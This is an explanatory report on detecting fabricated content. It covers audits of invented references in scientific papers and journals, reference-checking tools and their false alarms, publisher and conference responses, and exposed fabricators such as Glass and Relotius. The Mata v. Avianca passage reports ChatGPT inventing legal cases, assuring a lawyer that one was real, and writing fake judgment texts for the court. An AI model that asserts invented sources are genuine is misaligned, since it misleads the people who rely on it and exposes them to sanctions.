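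In one test, checkers had to score accurate summaries higher than shuffled ones. FActScore had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4o-mini compared the whole summary with the original book or transcript and did better, but its AUC was only 0.64.

The researchers then designed DoveScore, which also checks the order of events. It separates claims about events from descriptive claims, such as Curie's profession, whose order doesn't matter:

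> DoveScore = *a* × (share of event claims that are correct) × (order score) + (1 − *a*) × (share of descriptive claims that are correct)

Here *a* is the share of all claims that concern events. The order score is 1 minus the share of pairs of events that appear in the wrong order. The Curie story has three events, which form three pairs. Two pairs are in the wrong order because Pierre's death and Marie's later work should both come after the prize, so the order score is 1/3. The story has no descriptive claims and all its event claims are correct, so its DoveScore is 0.33, while its FActScore is 1.

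On MontageLie, DoveScore had an AUC of 0.65, much higher than FActScore's but barely higher than the same model's when it read the whole text. When only a few events were out of order, DoveScore's AUC was 0.58. All these tests used small or older models, so current models may do better. The stories were also artificial, though Zheng and colleagues had people check 200 of them and found that nearly all kept the original events and read smoothly.

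People can mislead in this way on purpose. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit human writing that contains deliberate or implied deception. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies the same problem in feeds of short posts. It distinguishes between the truth of each post, the conclusion the posts together support, and the conclusion a model draws from them.

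Part of the problem is how software splits a text into claims. In the Curie story, the word "then" adds the claim that the couple received the prize after Pierre's death. If the software kept that as a separate claim, it could look up the two dates and find that it is false.

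## Audits of references in published papers

Fabricated references are the easiest embedded fabrications to count. Software that checks ordinary claims often fails because it can't find a passage that settles the matter. With a reference, the checker knows exactly what to search for and only has to determine whether the work exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied references for this reason in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They also point out that scholarship has large searchable catalogues and several layers of review, so invented details should be rarer there than in a policy memo or a clinical note.

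A reference can mislead even when the work it cites exists. For example, a biography might cite *Radium and the New Concepts in Chemistry* for the claim that Curie lectured on 9 December 1911. The reference passes an existence check because the lecture is real, but it fails a support check because the printed text is dated 11 December. The large audits have done only existence checks, which require just a catalogue entry. A support check requires finding the full text and the right passage, then judging what the passage means.

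### An estimate from 111 million references

Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review. The preprints came from arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The rest were a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central (PMC), a free archive of biomedical journal articles.

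The researchers compared only titles, in four steps:

1. Software searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of scholarly works. This left 4.9% of references unmatched.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed entries that were probably not academic works, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%.
3. Software extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. The share fell to 1.54%.
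4. The researchers looked up what was left in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a clear match, or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

Some references that fail all four steps point to real works, but the title is garbled or the journal is obscure. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated that level as their method's usual error rate and counted only the later excess as invented. For example, if 1,000 of every 100,000 references were unmatched in 2022 and 1,390 in 2025, they would estimate that 390 per 100,000 were invented in 2025. This estimate doesn't show which of the 1,390 were invented.

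The excess grew fastest from mid-2024. The first column of figures below gives its size in August 2025, and the other two show how the share of papers with unmatched references had changed, in percentage points:

| Collection | Invented references | Papers with up to 10% unmatched | Papers with 50% or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | +3.6 | +0.1 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | +1.5 | +0.2 |
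| SSRN | 1.91% | +7.4 | +2.0 |
| PMC | 0.27% | +1.4 | +0.02 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references for all of 2025. Their data ended in August, so the estimate depends on the trend continuing through December.

They consider the estimate conservative, partly because their matching tolerated misspelled titles. Matching by title also misses references that pair a real title with false authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, found a reference with the correct title and venue of a real publication but an entirely wrong list of authors, all of them prominent in the field.

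The estimate could also be too high. Databases take time to add new publications, so a 2025 paper that cites other work from 2025 may have more unmatched references than a 2022 paper, even if its authors never used AI. Zhao and colleagues report that their sensitivity tests gave consistent results. They also found more invented references in papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing, and in the arXiv subfields where such writing was more common (correlation of 0.44). An indexing delay wouldn't easily explain the pattern across papers, but it might explain part of the pattern across fields, since fast-moving fields may both use more AI and cite more recent work.

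### Many papers with a few each

The last two columns of the table show that most of the growth came from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references were unmatched, or one to five in a list of 50. An editor who looked up five of those 50 at random would usually miss every unmatched one. If a few careless authors had produced most of these references, papers full of invented references would have become much more common than they did.

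Last authors on the affected papers had published less than authors on comparable papers, 62% less on arXiv and 27% less in PMC. Small teams also had higher rates of invented references than large ones. Both patterns make sense if experienced researchers sometimes notice that they have never heard of a supposedly important paper in their field. The invented references disproportionately name well-known researchers, which probably makes them harder to spot. When the named authors were real people, they had on average 69% more publications than authors named in comparable genuine references.

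Moderation at arXiv removed few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of their references were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. But they estimate that 78.8% of invented references passed moderation. The moderators don't systematically check references, and seem to have rejected these manuscripts for other faults that tend to accompany invented ones, so the 78.8% is not the failure rate of a reference check.

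The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PMC, where 85.3% of the apparently invented references remained. If some of these were real works missing from the databases, editors would have had no reason to remove them, so the survival rate for references that were actually invented may be lower. The highest-impact tenth of biomedical journals had the lowest rates of apparently invented references and the bottom tenth had the highest, but there was no clear trend among the journals in between.

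### A much lower count in *The Lancet*

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published another audit as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. They checked 125.6 million references from about 2.5 million PMC articles published between January 2023 and February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record it found with the details in the reference. If the two didn't match, the software applied filters to remove false alarms and then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The researchers classified a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of these databases, and as an ordinary error if the work existed but had the wrong identifier.

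They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, about 91% of which had only one or two. (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the total as 4,406, apparently because two digits were swapped.)

The audit used two rates that are easy to confuse. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The number of invented references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. One paper in 277 is about 36 in 10,000, so the affected papers in early 2026 averaged 1.6 invented references.

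Review articles had 16.7 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types. Review articles usually have longer reference lists, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that their authors were less careful.

For the last quarter of 2025, the *Lancet* audit found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. That is roughly 0.013% of the references checked, about a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PMC that August. The gap is smaller when measured by papers affected. The *Lancet* audit found at least one invented reference in about 0.2% of papers for 2025, while Zhao and colleagues found that the share of such papers had risen by 2 percentage points or more in every collection.

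Much of the difference probably comes from which references the *Lancet* audit could check. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that the audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed index gives each article. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) puts the excluded share at 23%. (*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) instead says that the verified references had either a DOI or a PubMed identifier.) An invented article has no PubMed number, so a reference to it can have one only if a person or software attached a different article's number. The excluded references are therefore the most likely to be invented.

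A commenter on Retraction Watch's article made a similar argument, describing a 2025 materials-science paper with at least nine apparently invented references, some credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The false DOIs didn't resolve. The audit didn't cover the paper because its journal isn't in PubMed. The comment is unverified, but it shows what kind of reference the audit would miss.

Practical Neurology also reports that the researchers estimated the precision of their flags but not their recall (the hit rate). CIDRAP gives the precision as 91%, and if that applies to the final count, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references were real works. Nobody knows how many invented references the software missed. Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity policy at Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked considerable detail about how the AI system worked. The true rate in biomedical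 journals probably lies between the two audits' figures.

Neither audit shows what caused any particular invented reference. The *Lancet* letter mentions paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, as another possible source. In one surgical journal, the same two core co-authors appeared on 11 papers, which covered subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria and contained 15 invented references in total.

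### Real names and working links

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, looked at individual inventions more closely. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, had scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and reported 100 invented references in 53 of them. Between three and five experts had reviewed each paper. Ansari sorted the references by their most obvious fault:

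| Main fault | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real engineering journal |
| Real and invented details mixed | 27 | Nine real co-authors of a 2020 paper, with the wrong title, volume and page numbers |
| Working link to a different paper | 4 | An invented title with the arXiv number of an unrelated paper |
| Unfilled template | 2 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
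| Plausible title that doesn't exist | 1 | An article on the inner workings of GPT-2, credited to "Nanda, N." |

Quick checks would miss many of these. A reviewer who recognises the nine authors may not look at the page numbers, and one who clicks the arXiv link will find a real paper. Ansari also labelled a secondary fault in each reference, and for 29 more this was a working link to the wrong paper. About a third of the 100 would therefore pass a test of whether their links work. To catch them, the reviewer has to compare the title and authors on the linked page with those in the reference.

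These categories are rough, because Ansari was the only coder and relied on the company's notes. Ansari's main finding, that every reference combined several kinds of deception, follows from the method, which required two labels for every reference. Some labels also conflict. By definition, a reference with "everything invented" has no real identifier, yet Ansari also gave some of these the label for a working link.

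The reviewers probably never read the entry containing the name "Firstname Lastname", because nobody could find that name plausible. The other 98 may have got through for the same reason, so we can't conclude that they would have fooled anyone who read them.

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used their program, RefChecker, to count only references to works that don't exist or references with substantially wrong author lists. They found at least two likely inventions in roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025, whereas GPTZero found at least one in only about 1% of the papers it scanned from the same conference. The two counts can't both be close to the truth unless their definitions of an invented reference differ greatly, so checking whether a reference exists is evidently less straightforward than it sounds.

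### Why most flags are false alarms

A study of computational linguistics papers shows where the difficulty lies. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. From 741,656 references, they selected those that seemed to cite arXiv preprints or papers from the field's main conferences, and compared each title with database records using the formula

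> similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other ÷ length of the longer title)

The software flagged a reference if no record had a similarity score of at least 0.9. Curie's title, *Radium and the New Concepts in Chemistry*, has 40 characters including spaces. Leaving out "the" and a space takes four edits, so the similarity is 0.90 and the reference just passes. Changing "Chemistry" to "Physics" takes seven edits and gives 0.825, so the software would flag it.

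The software flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers then checked the flagged references by hand, stopping on each paper once they found an invented one. They counted a reference as invented if they couldn't find the work, or if the closest match differed in at least two important details.

| Flagged references in a paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed invention |
|---|---|---|
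| 1 | 2,256 | 123 (5%) |
| 2 | 526 | 76 (14%) |
| 3 | 91 | 37 (41%) |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 (77%) |

Only one flagged paper in ten had a confirmed fabrication. Many of the other flags occurred because software misread the PDF or split a reference in the wrong place. Such mistakes seldom happen several times in one paper, so four flags are good evidence of fabrication. But a conference that investigated only papers with four or more flags would have found 59 of the 295 affected papers.

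The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, or from 0.28% to 2.59% of the total. At EMNLP 2025 the share was 3.7%. These are minimum figures, because Sakai and colleagues didn't check references to other kinds of publication and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. *Testing Our Foundations* likewise confirmed only 30 of its 464 flagged references as invented, all of them in the most recent papers.

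Badalova and Mayr tested five free reference-checking programs on 104 references from three documents. They had checked all the references by hand and found 33 that were invented or otherwise faulty.

| Program | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 51% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 31% |
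| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 47% |

HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than faulty ones, so its flags did not help identify faulty references in this test. The other programs' precision would be much lower in practice, because almost a third of the test references were faulty and faulty references are normally rarer. If only 1% of references were faulty, about 2% of RefChecker's flags would be correct.

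The test was small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document. The faults also included problems such as an out-of-date publication status. The program's developers don't count such discrepancies as invented references, and they search the web again for unresolved cases, so their NeurIPS figure should include far fewer false alarms than this table implies. Still, the results are a good reason for a person to check every flag before accusing an author.

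### What a reference gives away by itself

The audit *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* tested whether anyone can recognise invented references without looking them up. It asked ten language models for references in four fields and checked the 69,557 they produced against three databases.

A title was much more likely to match a real work if more than one model gave it. The match rate was 16.5% for titles from only one model, 87.4% for titles from two, and 95.6% for titles from three or more. Titles that the same model repeated were also more likely to be real. Of those a model produced in at least two of three attempts, 88.9% matched a real work, compared with 28.6% of those it produced only once.

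The rise from 16.5% to 95.6% exaggerates the benefit for someone who uses a single model. The first figure covers only titles that no other model gave, so it leaves out the famous works that most models cite. When all references are counted, the models' references matched a real work between 43% and 89% of the time. Requiring three models to agree would also discard every real work that only one or two of them mention, probably the obscure papers that a researcher most needs help finding.

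The audit also included a classifier based only on the text of each reference, using 27 features such as the number of authors, the year and the length of the journal's name. Its AUC was 0.876, meaning that it would rate a random unmatched reference as more suspicious than a random matched one 87.6% of the time. The best single feature had an AUC of only 0.619. Unmatched references tended to list fewer authors, and only 5% included "et al.", compared with 22% of matched ones. The classifier's AUC averaged 0.834 on references from a model left out of its training data, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

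These models often produced references that were slightly too simple, so internal cues are more useful for detecting fabricated references than they would be if fabrications looked just like facts. Someone who can't search a database would do better with such a classifier than by guessing.

However, the labels are doubtful. The audit counted a reference as hallucinated if it scored below 80 out of 100 when matched with a database record, and 58.3% of this group scored between 65 and 79. When another model searched the web for 75 references in that range, it classified 71 as real. If that sample is typical, more than half of the references counted as hallucinated were real works with imperfect details. Counting them as real would reduce the overall hallucination rate from 42% to 17%. The score also depended partly on authors and year, which were among the classifier's most important features,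 so the classifier may have learned partly to recognise untidy references to real works.

Even if the labels were right, the classifier would be of limited use for published papers. Its accuracy was 79%, and if that held equally for real and invented references, a flag would raise the probability that an arXiv reference was invented from 0.39% to about 1.5%. Flags could be used to decide which references to look up first, but that probability is far too low to conclude that a flagged reference is false.

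### Invented references that turn up in a search

An existence check fails if the database also lists the invented work. When a paper with an invented reference appears online, software that indexes its reference list can create an entry for the invented work. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that matched no real publication but already appeared in other papers' reference lists.

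Copying of invented references could also affect their own estimate. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed several papers citing a work with the same title. This rule is a sensible way to recognise real works that databases haven't indexed, but it would also accept an invented reference that several authors had copied. The method will miss more invented references as copying becomes more common.

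Ansari traced one likely case of copying. A NeurIPS paper cited a 2022 article called *Neuralrgb-d*, which isn't in the proceedings given in the citation. The same false reference had appeared in the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the error from that first version, though a person could also have copied it. If models learn such errors, agreement between them will become weaker evidence that a work exists.

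Authors can therefore cite an invented work without having used a language model. Sakai and colleagues point out that the entry may have come from Google Scholar or a reference manager, so they argue that an invented reference alone shouldn't lead to an immediate penalty, and that authors should have tools to check their lists before submission.

The safest way to check that a cited work exists is to find the work itself, on the publisher's website or in a library, and compare its title, authors and year with the reference. Its appearance in other papers' reference lists doesn't prove that it exists, because their authors may have cited a work that nobody wrote.

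### Whether the source supports the claim

Much less is known about how often papers cite real works for claims those works don't support. Zhao and colleagues say this problem is more common than invented references and harder to detect, but they didn't measure it. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, made a similar criticism of the *Lancet* audit, telling Retraction Watch that invented references were "low-hanging fruit" and that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations by AI were a bigger problem that nobody could yet detect reliably.

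Medical papers contained citation errors long before chatbots existed. The *Lancet* letter cites systematic reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals. CIDRAP's account doesn't separate minor slips, such as a wrong page number, from misrepresented findings, so the figure doesn't show how often sources fail to support the claims that cite them. The figure does suggest that journals weren't routinely checking references before AI made it easy to invent them.

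Software isn't yet an easy solution. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test on astrophysics papers, even the system that had to read the cited papers missed more than half of the planted citation errors. A person can do better on a few references but can't read 50 papers to check one article, and some of those papers will be behind a paywall.

Auditors can reduce the number of support checks by starting with the references that matter most. Hosseini and David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health distinguish references that affect a paper's scientific conclusions from those that don't, whereas the existence audits give both kinds the same weight. In a review that combines the results of earlier trials, the references are in effect the data, so one misreported trial can change the conclusion. But a misused reference in an introductory sentence about how common a disease is may not affect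 the conclusion at all.

### What arXiv, conferences and journals now require

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. They face a one-year ban, after which arXiv will only take their papers once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. 404 Media quotes his examples of sufficient evidence, which include hallucinated references and leftover comments from the model. The librarian Aaron Tay notes that Dietterich described the penalty in a thread on X rather than on a formal arXiv page.

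The evidence has to be "incontrovertible", as arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, repeated to the CERN Courier (2026) in July. This condition protects authors whose references are real but missing from the databases, but it limits how many cases arXiv can pursue. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 3,353 invented references appeared in arXiv papers in August 2025 alone, and somebody would have to confirm each one by hand. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but warned that it might be impossible to enforce at scale.

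Some conferences have begun to screen every paper. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) ran software on the final versions of papers accepted for its 2026 conference, and senior organisers checked every flag. ACL announced that over 100 papers cited works that don't exist, and rejected them all. Those papers have to go through the normal resubmission process. GPTZero says EMNLP has arranged for it to scan every reference in every submission. Senior programme committee members will examine the flags. They may reject a paper over a single unverifiable reference and bar all its authors from the 2026 and 2027 conferences. That is much stricter than Sakai and colleagues recommend, and an author who copied a bad entry from Google Scholar could receive the same penalty as one who never checked a chatbot's output.

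NeurIPS took a less definite position after GPTZero's findings about its 2025 papers. Its board said that language model use was evolving rapidly and that it was monitoring developments. The blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) interprets this as uncertainty about what to do with the affected papers.

Journals have mostly been slower to act. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts back to their authors if references look suspicious, and usually rejects them if more than a small proportion of the references are affected or the problem seriously damages the manuscript's integrity. PLOS said it was exploring ways to screen references across all its journals.

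Editors also disagree about papers already in print. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of leading medical journals, argue that a journal should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. Topaz and Resnik think the decision should depend on what the reference was for. Topaz would retract a paper whose conclusions rely on invented works, and gave the example of one in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be invented. He thinks a correction may be more proportionate for one or two incidental references.

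Cost is no longer a good reason to skip checking whether cited sources exist. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan at about four cents per paper, or roughly $210 for all the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Checking the flagged references by hand takes much more work. Checking whether sources support the claims they are cited for would take more still, and these screening programmes don't attempt it. ACL tells authors to confirm that every source they cite is relevant as well as real, but its screening tested only whether the sources exist.

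## How known fabrications were found out

Conferences can use software to scan the references in every paper, but the best-known fabrications in journalism came to light when one reporter began looking things up, after editors and professional fact-checkers had approved the text.

### Stephen Glass and his notes

Stephen Glass wrote 42 articles for *The New Republic*, an American political magazine, in the 1990s. He began fabricating in June 1996 with one invented quotation, in which an unnamed source mocked a congressman, and by the end he was inventing whole articles. The Supreme Court of California describes the case in detail in *In re Glass* (2014), its decision refusing him a licence to practise law.

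Stephen Glass mixed fact and fabrication in some of his work. In April 1998 the magazine *George* published his long article about Vernon Jordan, an adviser to President Clinton. Two paragraphs on Jordan's behaviour towards women relied on sources who didn't exist, and another paragraph quoted an invented watchdog group and invented company officials. *George* later told its readers that the fabrications were mixed with reliable reporting and hard to separate from it.

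Glass gave forged notes to *The New Republic*'s fact-checkers. One of them, Joseph Landau, testified that Glass had a better reputation for accuracy than other writers because his notes were so thorough. When Landau couldn't confirm something, Glass would promise to phone the source and soon come back with confirmation. Glass also tended to leave the checking until the last minute, so it was rushed. *Shattered Glass at The New Republic* (Robertson, 1998) reports that he had held a junior post at the magazine that amounted to fact-checking, so he knew how the process worked.

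Glass had written both the article and the notes used to check it, so their agreement was no evidence that the article was true, even though comparing the two feels like external verification. The checks also did harm, because each successful one gave Landau more confidence in Glass.

The article that exposed Glass was "Hack Heaven", about a 15-year-old who broke into the computers of a software company called Jukt Micronics and was then offered a job there. Adam Penenberg, who covered cybercrime for the Forbes Digital Tool website, had never heard of the company or the break-in, and at first thought he had missed a great story. He described his checks in *lies, damned lies, and fiction* (1998). He used search engines to look for the company's website and found none. California's tax board told him that Jukt Micronics had never paid taxes, and the office of the secretary of state had no record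 of it. The only reference to the company in a large news database was in Glass's article.

The missing website meant little in 1998, but a "big-time" Californian software company should have been in the state's tax and company records. Penenberg also asked the relevant officials and broadcasters about a law that 21 states were supposedly considering, a police project in 18 states and a series of radio announcements in Nevada, and they had never heard of them.

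When the magazine's editor, Charles Lane, challenged him, Glass made more evidence overnight, including notes, business cards, a voicemail box, newsletters and a website for the company. He also persuaded his brother to pose as a source. All of this came from Glass, although a business card or a voice on the phone looks more independent than a reporter's notes. Lane learned more by going with him to the building in Maryland where a hackers' convention had supposedly taken place, because someone who worked there said there had been no such convention.

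Lane said afterwards that fact-checking "is not a defense against a systematic deception of this kind". That is true of the checking his magazine did, but Penenberg's calls to public offices were also fact-checking, and they worked because Glass couldn't falsify California's tax records. Salon (1998) pointed out that the names of the invented organisations should have made any knowledgeable technology editor suspicious. This is easier to see in hindsight, since Penenberg knew the field well and still assumed at first that the story was true.

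A representative of the actor Alec Baldwin had earlier disputed Glass's claim that Baldwin handed out autographs on a campaign bus tour. Glass rejected the complaint in print, and the matter seemed to end in his favour. Years later he admitted that the article contained fabrications. Checking with an outside source can turn up the truth and still fail to expose a fabrication if the editor believes the author.

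In its history of the case, the court wrongly says that "Hack Heaven" appeared in *George*. Penenberg and Robertson both place it in the 18 May 1998 issue of *The New Republic*. Nothing in the judgment would alert a reader to the error, because Glass did write for *George* that spring.

### Claas Relotius and the people he described

The German news magazine *Der Spiegel* had far more checkers, with 60 journalists in its fact-checking department, according to DW's *Der Spiegel files suit against fallen star*. They still approved the work of Claas Relotius, who published close to 60 stories there over about seven years, as the Columbia Journalism Review reports, and won the German Reporter Prize four times.

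Many of Claas Relotius's inventions concerned real people and places. Arab News lists among them a telephone interview with the parents of the American football player Colin Kaepernick and a sign reading "Mexicans Keep Out" at the edge of a town in Minnesota. Der Spiegel says its checkers verified the facts in every article but trusted reporters' accounts of what they had seen and heard on the ground, which is where Relotius invented details.

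In late 2018, the magazine assigned Relotius and another reporter, Juan Moreno, to write about the border between Mexico and the United States. Moreno doubted his colleague's account of an armed militia in Arizona. He went there and interviewed the people Relotius claimed to have spent time with, and some insisted they had never met him, Alabama Public Radio (2018) reported. Moreno's evidence also showed that Relotius had faked emails from people in his stories, according to The Local's *‘I’m no Mother Teresa’* (2018). As with Glass's business cards, an editor who accepted those emails as confirmation would have been relying on evidence the reporter had made himself.

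Moreno needed several weeks to convince the magazine, according to the Organization of News Ombudsmen's *The Relotius Scandal*. He and Relotius had never met and had spoken only once by phone. Schuler, in *Telling it like it is*, reports that Moreno thinks this is one reason he could expose Relotius, since nearly everyone who knew Relotius liked him. A checker can also be personally independent of the author, which most of the magazine's own staff were not.

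In November 2015, a reader who said he edited specialist journals checked Relotius's story "Blindgänger" with a simple Google search and emailed a calm, detailed list of its errors to the editor-in-chief's address. The secretaries forwarded the email the same day, but Relotius stayed at the magazine until December 2018. *Fakten versus literarische Qualität* (2019) quotes the findings of the magazine's commission of inquiry about the email.

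A Brookings commentary argues that his inventions should have been easy to disprove, because a checker could have contacted a woman he described and the US government keeps careful records of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, where he set another story. This is right about named people and prisoners in official records. It is less clear how a checker in Hamburg could have verified a remark that an unnamed man supposedly made in a bar, apart from asking the reporter.

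### Hoaxes on Wikipedia

The Glass and Relotius cases are memorable, but two cases can't show what is typical. Using Wikipedia's record of every edit, Kumar, West and Leskovec studied 21,218 hoaxes (*Disinformation on the Web*, 2016). Each was an article about something that didn't exist, and editors had flagged the article as a hoax and then deleted it.

Trusted volunteers inspect new articles, usually within an hour. Of the hoaxes eventually discovered, editors flagged 90% within an hour of this inspection, 92% within a day and 96% within a month. One in a hundred lasted more than a year. A hoax that had survived its first day had an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. The volunteers quickly removed the obvious hoaxes, so those that remained were harder to recognise or had fewer readers.

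Kumar and colleagues compared hoaxes that had lasted at least a month, and had attracted at least five views a day, with real articles created on the same days:

| | Real articles | Successful hoaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 71 words | 134 words |
| Another article mentioned the subject before creation | 60% | 40% |
| If so, first mention came less than an hour before creation | under 5% | 24% |
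| Author had registered within the previous hour | about 3% | 25% |

The third row suggests that some hoaxers first planted a mention of their subject in another article. Anonymous users had added 45% of the first mentions of hoaxes, compared with only 19% for real subjects, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers. A reader who searched Wikipedia for confirmation would then find a second article that seemed to support the first.

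The researchers also tested how well people recognise hoaxes by reading. They paired 64 successful hoaxes with real articles and asked paid raters to pick the hoax in each pair without searching the web or following links. The raters were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to suspect short articles with few links, although the hoaxes in the test were generally longer than the real articles. Content sometimes gave a hoax away, as with "Burger King Stunners", which almost everyone spotted, but only a third of raters recognised "TV5 (Malaysia)" as a hoax.

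A program that used the article's appearance, the author's editing history, earlier mentions and the links between related articles got 86% of the same pairs right. It got 47% right when it used appearance alone. The researchers had chosen real articles that matched the hoaxes in length, links and formatting, so the program could hardly have done better than chance from appearance. The comparison shows that its advantage came from information the hoaxer had not put in the article.

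This program consults records outside the article about its author and the subject's place in the encyclopedia, but it never tests a claim, so it is neither a pure plausibility check nor a lookup. In another test, on single articles, it was 92% accurate. If that held for hoaxes and real articles alike, and one article in a hundred was a hoax, about 10% of its flags would be correct. Somebody still has to look up the subject of each flagged article. When the program flagged an article about Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, an editor confirmed that it was a hoax and deleted it. The article had been on Wikipedia for almost seven years.

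Kumar and colleagues studied whole articles because Wikipedia has no way of marking one false fact in a mostly correct article. They mention a well-known example, the false claim that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been suspected of involvement in the Kennedy assassinations. Their program would probably be much less useful for finding this kind of error. If someone changed the date of Curie's lecture in her article, she would still have thousands of earlier mentions and a normal network of links. Only the editor's history might look unusual.

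Like invented references, hoaxes can spread into the sources that people use to check them. At least one nonfiction book had listed "Jar'Edo Wens" as a real Aboriginal god before editors exposed him as an invention in 2015.

### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier judgments, and language models can invent those as readily as journal articles. *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a case in a federal court in New York, made this widely known. Roberto Mata was suing an airline over an injury on a flight. His lawyers filed a document that argued a real legal question but cited several judgments that didn't exist, some of them under the names of real judges.

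One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT for the research. When he asked it whether one of the cases was real, ChatGPT answered that it was. His colleague signed the filing without looking up the cases. The airline's lawyers searched for them and couldn't find them. When the court ordered Mata's lawyers to provide copies, they submitted text that ChatGPT had written. The judge, Kevin Castel, asked the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided one of the cases about it, and the clerk found no record of it. Castel fined the lawyers $5,000.

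The sequence resembles what happened at *The New Republic*. Schwartz asked ChatGPT to confirm its own text, and the court's request for copies led to more text from ChatGPT. People settled the matter by consulting case records that neither Schwartz nor ChatGPT had written.

By mid-2026, a database kept by Damien Charlotin of the business school HEC Paris listed over 1,400 cases in which courts had dealt with AI errors, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. Some of the errors were in filings by people who represented themselves. Charlotin said the number of decisions had seemed to grow exponentially until the autumn of 2025 but had since levelled off at around 350 to 400 a quarter.

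Lawyers caught citing invented cases don't always check their citations afterward. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned an attorney who had promised not to cite invented cases again. According to one of the justices, he cited more at the end of the sentence after that promise.

An experiment at Boston University may help explain this. Researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and performs poorly on complex mathematics, then gave them both kinds of task. The warning made students significantly more likely to check the summaries but had no significant effect on whether they checked the mathematics. Some students said they already trusted the program's mathematical ability, and others blamed the time limit. Lawyers who have heard many warnings about chatbots can likewise fail to check a case database because they trust the program or are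 short of time.

Fabrications are unusually easy to catch in court filings. The opposing side has a strong reason to look for mistakes, judgments are in searchable databases, and a judge can punish whoever filed the document. Few other documents have all of these protections.

### Reports by consulting firms

In 2025 the Australian government published a report on its system of penalties for jobseekers, written by the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report contained references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The analysis was long and otherwise serious, and it had passed whatever reviews the firm and the department carried out.

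Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to refund part of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

Rudge's suspicion began with a plausibility check, which worked because he knew the supposed author's work. Senior researchers seem to recognise invented papers in their own fields in much the same way. He would have had less reason to question the false reference if it had named someone he didn't know. He could then confirm his suspicion against her actual publications. The firm could have made the same comparison before it sent the report.

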